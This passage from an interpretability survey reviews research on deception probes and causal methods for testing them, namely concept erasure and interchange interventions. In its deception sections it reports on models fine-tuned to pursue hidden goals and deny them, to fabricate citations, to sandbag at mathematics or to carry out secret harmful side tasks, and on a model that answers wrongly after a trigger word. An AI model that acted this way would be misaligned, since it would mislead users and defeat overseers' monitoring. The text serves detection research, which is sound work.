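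A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. They think it may have believed the prompt, in which case its claim to be Qwen would be an honest mistake.

A high AUROC on any of these scenarios shows that the probe separates examples by label, but the labels may mark role-play or obedience, so the score is not evidence of intent.

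### One signal or several?

Even without settling intent, researchers can ask whether the same probe works for different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with the instructed-pair method. They varied the pair of system prompts, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens used, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The system prompts explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

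These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The researchers had 57 pairs of prompts to draw on but compared only three layers on Gemma. The figures also describe the probes, not the model, since every probe for a given model read the same network. Still, two researchers may both train "a deception probe" but get very different detectors if they word their instructions differently.

Natarajan and colleagues found that changing the instruction mattered far more than changing the facts. This supports the claim that a probe's performance depends heavily on which instructions it learned to tell apart. They infer that the probes detect intent, but this goes too far, because a new instruction changes what the model has been told, the words in its context and perhaps the character it adopts, along with any intent. Their baseline probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

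There is better evidence about how probes perform on different types of deception. With the original prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts to 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince a questioner. On sandbagging it was 0.518, close to chance, although the same design had reached at least 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697, and one about concealment raised the sandbagging score to 0.657.

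The best single probe improved the average over ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked those probes after seeing the scores. The differences between probes still seem partly real, because the probe that came first on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

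Natarajan and colleagues then generated new test data for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. On its own type's data, the probe designed for that type ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give two or three, and beat the general probe for 12. But many probes did well on several types, and the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies rose and fell together. They acknowledge that part of what these probes capture is shared. The data support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests, namely that there is a common signal with some specialisation by type.

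Detection is similarly uneven for agents. When *AgentDecept* widened the target from falsification alone to include concealment and equivocation, the detection rate at 2% false alarms fell from 56.8% to 35.9%, even though most positive cases were still falsification.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, argues the opposite, that different models share a signal. Activations from two models are not directly comparable, because their entries mean different things and can even differ in number. Nyoma therefore described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, which gives 48 numbers for any model. Probes trained on these numbers in one model family had a mean AUROC of 0.933 in another. The mean was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed, from a role-play to a bluffing game. Within Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of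 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The largest model in these comparisons had 3.8 billion parameters. Every lie followed an instruction to lie or mislead, so the signal could be a shared representation of that instruction. It could also reflect prompt length, because the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, the result across languages held, as did transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma can't say whether length had inflated the original score or the padding disrupted Phi-3.

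*Rift* also controls for falsehood. One GPT-2 model learned to answer correctly except after a trigger word, when it gave wrong answers. Another learned only the wrong answers. Outside their eight strongest directions, the first model's activations during triggered answers were 2.1 to 2.3 times as spread out as the second model's. Nyoma attributes this to a conflict with the model's knowledge. Both models give the same wrong answers, so falsehood can't explain the difference, but the trigger word might, because only the first model's prompts contain it.

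The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Nyoma varied the model and the language but changed the kind of lie only a little, while Natarajan and colleagues mostly used one model and varied the kind of lie widely. Many models could share a signal for "I have been told to give a false answer", and a probe that detects it could still miss a spokesperson who plays down a safety problem.

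### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, rather than intent. Smith and colleagues had considered this target and expected similar difficulty, since belief is also hard to establish. The training data in *Telling FIBS* consist almost entirely of falsehoods that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, because these are easier to label.

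The dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations. Most of them end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the final reply is false:

| Earlier answer | Final reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Honest |
| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | Honest |

If the four rows are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label. A probe that responded only to deception as a topic would flag the last row, in which the model admits to a lie, and miss the second row. This design addresses the weakness that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in their own probes.

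The strongest test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One of them fabricates citations when asked about AI safety. The same denial of that goal is a lie from this model but true from another, so a classifier that sees only the conversation can do no better than chance on identical denials. In one such comparison, the probe's AUROC was 0.995, and at a threshold fixed beforehand it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

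Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with hidden goals concerning gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics.

Each comparison has a confound. The two models that give identical denials have different weights, and the denials from one model name different goals, one of which is familiar from fine-tuning. A probe trained on hidden goals might exploit either difference, but these probes were trained on ordinary falsehoods. It would be a strange coincidence if familiarity with a goal raised their scores in the same way as a false answer about an earlier reply. Of all the results on deception probes, this is the best evidence for a signal that tracks what the model itself takes to be false,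 and it holds the wording fixed.

However, the probes may add little to simply asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The test also counted lies only if a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had flagged them, so it excluded lies that left no trace there. The probes themselves were not given the reasoning.

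These failures raise the problem of belief again. One model secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt identifies as enterprise customers. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 when the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, but 0.75 when it gave the same denial to free users, where the probe caught 2% of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal. That could be right, but if every miss is taken to show that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe. They offer separate evidence from the mathematics model, for which the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour and so gave the model evidence of its goal.

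They also tested the probes on agents that were secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probes' best AUROCs on two benchmarks were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The secret instructions alone can't explain these scores, because the innocent examples included steps that the same agents took before they began the side task. The result supports a claim about false answers to a particular question. With a vaguer question, long episodes on one benchmark produced false alarms.

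Deception is still broader than knowingly saying something false. If the car dealer's chatbot hides the gearbox fault by talking at length about the new tyres, it may say nothing false, and then even a perfect falsehood probe would not flag the response. To detect the omission, the operator would have to ask the chatbot a question such as "Did you leave out anything the customer would want to know?" and run the probe on the answer.

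## What happens when the information is removed?

Even a perfect falsehood probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, measured how well probes can recover properties that a network's task does not require. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After one network was trained only on past-tense sentences, a probe could still distinguish past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

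Most of this information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information and solved the task just as well.

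These results don't show that the networks ignore such properties, because unnecessary properties may still influence the output. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether they do.

### Amnesic probing in four steps

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed taking the information away and watching what the model does without it:

1. Train a probe to check that the property is decodable from the activations at some layer.
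2. Erase the property, so that a newly trained probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations.
4. Compare the output with the original output, for instance by counting how often the model still predicts the right word.

If the model relied on the property, erasing it should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues call this approach counterfactual, but erasure is an intervention, which is the middle rung of the causal ladder as Joshi and colleagues apply it.

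The second step is the difficult one. An ideal edit would remove the property entirely (completeness) and leave every other property unchanged (intervention selectivity). Real edits fall short on both, and how far short depends on the method.

### Three ways to erase a property

The basic operation is projection. If *w* is a direction of length 1, projecting it out of an activation *x* gives

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *w*)*w*,

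where *x* · *w* is the score that a probe with weights *w* would give. With the deception probe's weights of (0.8, 0.6), the deceptive reply at (3, 1) becomes (0.6, −0.8), as before, and the honest reply at (1, 2) becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Both score 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. But a new probe with weights (0.6, −0.8) gives them scores of 1 and −1. The edit has disabled one probe without removing the information.

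Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repeating the removal. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier and remove its direction by projecting the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of activations it scores as zero. They then train another classifier on what remains, and continue until a new one fails. In the example, a second round would move both replies to (0, 0), erasing deception along with everything else. Real activations have many more dimensions, but INLP may still remove hundreds of directions. It guarantees only that the classifiers it has trained no longer work, so researchers have to check whether a different classifier would.

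Mean projection usually needs far fewer directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) average the activations in each class and project out the direction between the averages. If the averages for deceptive and honest replies are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), and projecting it out moves both averages to (1, 2). Removing gender from word vectors took one projection with this method and 10 to 15 with INLP. However, a few extreme activations can distort an average and therefore the projection.

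Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure is achieved if and only if every class has the same average activation. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as log loss. Mean projection therefore achieves linear erasure for two classes. Their own method, also called LEACE, achieves it for any number of classes. Of all the affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that achieve linear erasure, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

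The size of the change matters because a large change may damage other information. Suppose the first entry of an activation is a reply's length minus the average length. The second entry is the same number, plus 1 if the reply is deceptive or minus 1 if it is honest. If half the replies are deceptive and length is unrelated to honesty, the class averages differ only in the second entry. Mean projection sets that entry to zero, so a later layer can no longer read length from it. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first entry, which removes the honesty label but keeps the length.

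### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have equal averages after erasure and still differ greatly. Suppose four deceptive replies have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four honest replies all have the value 0. Both groups average 0, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. Even the unsquared values have an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this is possible because the guarantee concerns expected loss, not ranking.

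Neural networks can use such traces. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%. After mean projection, the figure was 81.6%. LEACE has the same limit because it equalises the averages but leaves differences in spread and in more complicated patterns.

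A stronger eraser can introduce new clues to the class. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) also equalised the classes' variances and covariances in sets of images. One of their methods treated each class differently, so it could leave such a clue in the images. Some modern networks eventually learned to use it and reached a lower loss than on the unedited images.

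Nonlinear erasure has since improved. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited representations of biographies with accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points above the majority baseline. People's professions could still be decoded with 73% to 75% accuracy. These results are encouraging, but another kind of probe might still recover gender.

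Erasure can also succeed overall but fail within groups. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies where gender is no longer linearly decodable overall but is still decodable among nurses. The same could happen to a deception signal that points one way in car sales and the opposite way in financial reports. Honest and deceptive conversations would have equal averages across both topics, but a probe trained on either topic would still detect deception within it.

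### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues tested six linguistic properties in BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased each property from the final layer with INLP and counted BERT's correct predictions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before they erased anything.

Deleting directions may harm a model whatever they encode. Their first control therefore removed the same number of random directions. The difference between the two accuracies estimates how much of the damage comes from losing that property in particular:

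| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure | Drop beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.47 | 12.31 | 44.2 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.65 | 61.92 | 27.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.56 | 83.14 | 9.4 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.31 | 7.05 | 5.3 |
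| Phrase starts | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.75 | 94.21 | −0.5 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.86 | 94.32 | −0.5 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependencies, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence is good for parts of speech and named entities but poor for dependencies. Erasing dependency information lowered prediction accuracy by 87 points, but INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions to do it, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy almost as much. With so little of the activation left, the experiment could hardly have shown what the dependency information contributed.

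The second control tests whether the edit removed more than the target property. Elazar and colleagues appended a small trained vector encoding each word's true label to the edited activation, then retrained the output layer. If the missing property explains the damage, accuracy should recover. It rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech, 92.7% for fine part of speech and 73.8% for dependencies. Adding labels and retraining also raised the unedited model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points from its original 94%, so the fair comparison is with that higher figure. Accuracy therefore recovered fully for coarse part of speech but fell about 5 points short for fine part of speech.

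Erasing part of speech affected BERT's predictions for some kinds of words much more than others. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A single figure for how much BERT uses part of speech averages over these differences.

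A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, and phrase boundaries are the clearest example. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information from the final layer slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to BERT's predictions (a rank correlation of 0.085).

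That correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a substantial relationship. The result also depends on the measure of importance. Using the last column of the table instead of the full drop in accuracy gives a rank correlation of about 0.6 between importance and probe accuracy, mainly because dependencies are no longer the most important property. These data therefore don't show that probe accuracy is uninformative about which properties the model uses, although high accuracy doesn't guarantee use.

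### The same experiment with better erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for parts of speech and dependencies. They reran INLP and compared it with the two more economical methods. These are the drops in accuracy beyond random removal, in percentage points:

| Property | INLP, original | INLP, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
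|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 27.7 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 44.2 | −9.7 | 28.5 | 23.1 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 5.3 | −4.1 | 14.5 | 6.9 |

For coarse part of speech, the original effect is more than seven times the LEACE effect, even though the model, property and task are the same. Collateral damage is a likely explanation, because INLP removed 240 directions in the rerun, while mean projection and LEACE removed 12. Subtracting the effect of 240 random directions corrects for only part of that damage if the directions INLP chooses carry more useful information than random ones. Incomplete linear erasure doesn't explain the difference, because probes fell below the majority baseline after both mean projection and LEACE.

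Rerunning INLP did not reproduce the original finding for fine part of speech. This time INLP removed 765 directions, and removing random directions did more harm than removing those directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to random factors that affect how many rounds INLP needs. Their published figures come from single runs, though they report that repeat runs gave similar results.

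When the researchers restored the true labels, accuracy also recovered better after the newer methods, returning to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties, compared with 87.1% to 96.6% after INLP. This is good evidence that the newer methods remove less unrelated information than INLP does.

Their success against random removal is less impressive, because removing 12 random directions lowered BERT's score by less than 0.2 points. Removing almost any informative direction would have lowered it more. A stricter control would erase an unrelated property that is about as easy to decode. As another useful check, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax with LEACE and then tested networks on translating content words one at a time, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly.

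Belrose and colleagues found the same dependence on method in larger models. They erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, from the first onward, refitting the eraser each time. The model normally needs 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text, and random removal left this unchanged. LEACE raised it to 1.73 bits. An older method called SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection when there are two classes, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed by a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Judged by the increase over random removal, the model appeared to rely on part of speech about two and a half times as much with SAL as with LEACE.

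The choice of erasure method can even change the ranking of properties. In the original BERT experiment, coarse part of speech mattered more than dependencies, but with mean projection and LEACE it mattered less. A claim about how much a model uses a property therefore has to name the erasure method, the layer and the task. "BERT relies moderately on part of speech" is too vague to test, unlike "Erasing coarse part of speech from BERT's final layer with LEACE lowers word accuracy by 3.8 points more than random removal does."

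### When erasure changes nothing

If erasing a signal leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use that signal, but there are at least three other explanations.

Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have a redundant copy of the information. If researchers erase information about the gearbox fault from the activation at the last token of a customer's question, attention in the next layer can copy it back from the token where the fault was first mentioned. Later layers may also recompute an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy.

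A second possibility is that nonlinear traces of the information remain. If a small neural network can recover gender with 85% accuracy, the later layers of a transformer may be able to as well, since they are also nonlinear. This risk is smaller in the main BERT experiment, where the edit came after the last transformer layer and little processing followed.

Finally, the model may have already used the information in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT does this with phrase boundaries, and some of their results support this. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries reduced performance most in the middle layers (the fifth and seventh for phrase starts, the sixth for phrase ends). Even at the final layer, erasing them reduced performance more than random removal did, by 0.6 points for starts and 1.1 for ends. The null result in the main experiment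 therefore applies only to the final layer and to a task in which BERT could already see the answer.

Erasing at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did, addresses the first and third problems better than a single edit. But it doesn't remove nonlinear traces, and it creates more chances for unintended damage to the model. With INLP, erasing at every layer was impractical because this damage would have turned the model's output into gibberish.

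### When erasure changes the output

A positive result has a different weakness, because a probe's labels may match more than one property. Suppose every deceptive reply in the car dealer's data contains sales talk and no honest reply does. Suppose also that one entry of the activation tracks deception and another tracks sales talk, so deceptive replies are at (1, 1) and honest ones at (0, 0). Mean projection removes the direction through both points and moves every reply to (0, 0). If the chatbot now discloses the fault, it may have been relying on either entry.

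Comparing with the removal of a random direction doesn't help here, because that would rarely affect either property so strongly. Restoring the true labels doesn't help either. In these data, all the deceptive replies and none of the honest ones contain sales talk, so the labels give the model back both pieces of information. The researchers need honest replies with sales talk and deceptive replies without it, just as they did to find out what the probe had learned.

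Real correlations are usually weaker, but they still confound the result. Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. They also acknowledge that a model given the true labels and a retrained output layer can compensate for the loss of unrelated information. Recovery therefore shows that the labels are enough to repair the damage, but it doesn't show that nothing else was missing.

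### Safety concepts

Researchers have mostly used amnesic probing on grammar. No published study appears to apply the full method, with both controls, to harm or deception in a current language model. Several experiments are similar but don't answer the same question.

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 subtracted the vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations. This shifted every activation by the same amount, so the difference between the average activations for tests and for real use did not change. At the edited layer, a linear probe with an adjusted threshold would still distinguish the two equally well. The audit was therefore a steering experiment and did not erase the model's ability to tell tests from real use.

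*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes weights instead of editing activations. It reports that different aspects of how models understand harmfulness are largely separable. Removing weights provides evidence about which parts of a network support which abilities, but it does not test whether the network was using the signal a harm probe detects. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to estimate how much a concept influences predictions, but the concepts are medical symptoms and the largest of its three models has 1.5 billion parameters.

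In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained models to stop basing their preferences on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophantic behaviour decreased, but newly fitted linear probes could still detect sycophancy in the models' representations. This is a safety-relevant case in which a signal stays decodable while its influence on behaviour falls. Because the training changed the models, the experiment does not measure how much the original models relied on the signal.

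Safety concepts also make the method harder to apply. BERT's task has one correct word per position, but a chatbot can hide a gearbox fault over several paragraphs, so the edit would have to cover every token of the reply. Restoring the true labels requires labels that researchers trust, and they have few for deceptive intent. Belrose and colleagues asked in 2023 for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with behavioural measures of whether the model changes as expected. To run such a test on the car dealer's chatbot, researchers would erase knowledge of the fault at every layer and count how often the chatbot still steers customers away from the gearbox. They would also have to check that it can still answer an ordinary question about the tyres.

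## What happens when the information is swapped?

Erasing a property usually makes a model's predictions worse, but so does most other damage. Swapping one value of the property for another is a more precise test, because researchers can say beforehand which new answer the model should give.

### From singular to plural

In the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", a language model should prefer "locks" to "lock". Suppose a researcher suspects that the model encodes the number of the subject along a single direction and uses it to choose the verb. She can test this with an interchange intervention:

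1. Run the model on this sentence (the base) and record the activation at the blank in some layer.
2. Do the same for "The boys with the keys ___ the door" (the source).
3. In the base activation, replace the part along the number direction with the corresponding part of the source activation.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation and see which verb the model prefers.

In an example with two-entry activations, the number direction is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (1, −2) and the source activation is (0, 5). Their scores along the number direction are −1 and 4, a difference of 5. The edit adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base activation, which becomes (4, 2). It now scores 4, like the source, but its score along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 2. If the model now prefers "lock", changing the score along the number direction was enough to change the verb.

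There are only two possible verb forms, so the swap might have changed the model's output just by damaging the representation. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, which is why researchers run many.

### What 0.9 and 0.6 mean

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. An accuracy of 0.9 means that the model chose the predicted verb after 90 of 100 swaps. It doesn't measure how much of the information the direction carries or how much of the network the hypothesis explains.

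How good a score is depends on the pairs of sentences. Suppose the subjects differ in number in half of the pairs, so the verb should change, and agree in the other half, so it should stay the same. If the swaps have no effect, the score is 0.5. If the swaps never change a verb that should stay the same, a score of 0.6 means that the verb changed in only 20% of the pairs where it should have, and 0.9 means that it changed in 80%. If the subjects differ in number in every pair, the score is 0 when the swaps have no effect, so 0.6 is a much stronger result.

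The effect of a swap would be harder to score for the car dealer's chatbot. A researcher could use a conversation about the car with the gearbox fault as the base and the same conversation about a car with no faults as the source. If the chatbot uses the swapped signal to decide what to hide, it should stop steering customers away from the subject of the gearbox. Someone would have to judge whole replies, because a single token wouldn't show whether it had stopped.

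### Matching a network to an algorithm

The hypothesis about verbs amounts to a small algorithm: find the subject's number, then pick the matching verb form. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Let τ be the mapping that translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. Then for every input *x* and every intervention *I*,

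τ(network after *I*, run on *x*) = algorithm after τ(*I*), run on τ(*x*).

For an algorithm to describe a network exactly, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues note in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that this rarely holds exactly in practice. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely it holds.

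The choice of mapping can decide the result, as their smallest example shows. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables and checks that both are true.

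With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for *x*₁ gives the algorithm two true inputs, so it predicts "true". If *h*₁ is supposed to hold *x*₁, the swap in the network changes *h*₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves *h*₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network still outputs "false".

But each hidden value mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) by 20 degrees recovers *x*₁ and *x*₂ as separate coordinates. If the researchers swap the coordinate for *x*₁ and rotate back, the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm therefore fits the network when its variables are matched to the rotated coordinates instead of to individual neurons.

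Nobody knows the right rotation for a real model in advance, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns one by gradient descent. It adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers must choose beforehand how many dimensions each variable may occupy, although a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that too.

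The search found perfect matches (100%) in two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, and the proposed variable was whether the original word entails its replacement, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then found that the subspace for entailment could be split into representations of the two words, so it held their identities rather than the relation between them. The subspace for equality could not be split that way. A perfect score therefore supports the claim that swapping the subspace has the same effect as swapping the relation, but it doesn't show whether the network has already computed the relation at that point.

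### How clean are the edits?

A swap can succeed and still change more than its target. In 2024, Huang and colleagues released RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether interpretability methods can separate related attributes of the same thing. If a researcher swaps a city's country, for instance, the model should name the new country when asked where the city is, but its answer about the language spoken there should stay the same.

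Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, built a similar test for edits that use probes. They score each edit with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. Let δ be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which for a two-valued property is simply how far the probability of one value has moved. The scores are:

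- completeness of a change = 1 − δ(verdict after the edit, certainty of the new value)
- completeness of a removal = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × δ(verdict after the edit, equal probabilities), where *k* is the number of possible values
- intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(verdict on another property after the edit, verdict before)/*m*, where *m* is the largest shift possible from the starting point
- reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity/(completeness + selectivity), the harmonic mean.

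Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. A second validation probe tracks whether "keys" is singular or plural. Its probability for "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after the edit. That is a shift of 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so intervention selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.9/1.4 = 0.64, which is below their ordinary average of 0.7 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower score. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

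Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with Wikipedia sentences in which the verb was missing. The target was the number of the subject. The other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, where that noun was not the subject. None of the methods copies anything from a second sentence, so these are not interchange interventions in the strict sense. Four of them push the activation until a probe reads the opposite number, and two remove the number. These are the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting:

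| Method | Edit | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | change, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | change, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | change, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | change, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

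Changing grammatical number was more reliable than removing it in nearly every layer. The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both use the same classifiers. INLP deletes the directions those classifiers find, while AlterRep moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries. AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT normally preferred the right verb form in 98.6% of sentences, but under most settings AlterRep made it prefer the wrong one almost every time. Nonlinear changes were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

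The validation probes also make errors. In the final layer they identified the subject's number correctly in 99.4% of cases but the other noun's number in only 88.4%, so the selectivity scores depend on the weaker probe. The low completeness of removal is even more doubtful. A perfect removal should leave the validation probe at 50–50, but the probe was never trained on an activation without a number, and English has no sentences that would produce one. Its confident prediction on such an activation may come from how it extrapolates and not from leftover information, as Canby and colleagues suggest. Researchers usually check erasure by training a new probe on the edited activations, which is a different test. Canby and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a change is easier to verify than a removal, but weaker evidence that removal leaves more information behind.

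### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma already questioned such edits in 2022, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Canby and colleagues summarise the objection as a concern that most of an edit's effect may come from damaging properties that correlate with the target. If singular subjects tend to have singular nouns near them, a probe for the subject's number will partly track the nearby noun's number, and an edit along the probe's direction will change how the model encodes both.

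Canby and colleagues left such correlations in the data for the probes that guide the edits, since researchers often cannot remove them in practice. Where a noun stood between subject and verb in their test sentences, it was singular after about 86% of singular subjects and 71% of plural ones. They conclude that the most serious limitations generally affect only removal. However, both removal methods scored higher than any of the methods that change a value on intervention selectivity, which measures how well an edit avoids collateral damage. This comparison favors removal, because an edit that does little also disturbs little. The selectivity score also covers just one other property, so an edit could score 1 and still disturb tense or topic. Kumar and colleagues' objection therefore applies to swaps as well, and researchers who claim that a swap was clean should name the properties they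 checked.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that copies its input to its output. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the middle value plus the last, so the output is *x*. The first value has no connection to the output. The middle value could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The last value carries the signal.

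Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher swaps along the direction that combines the first and middle values equally. The base's hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. She would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the third value, which actually carries it, is still 1. The output changed because the first value differed between the two inputs, and the swap transferred part of that difference to the middle value, which had been 0 and so had not affected the output.

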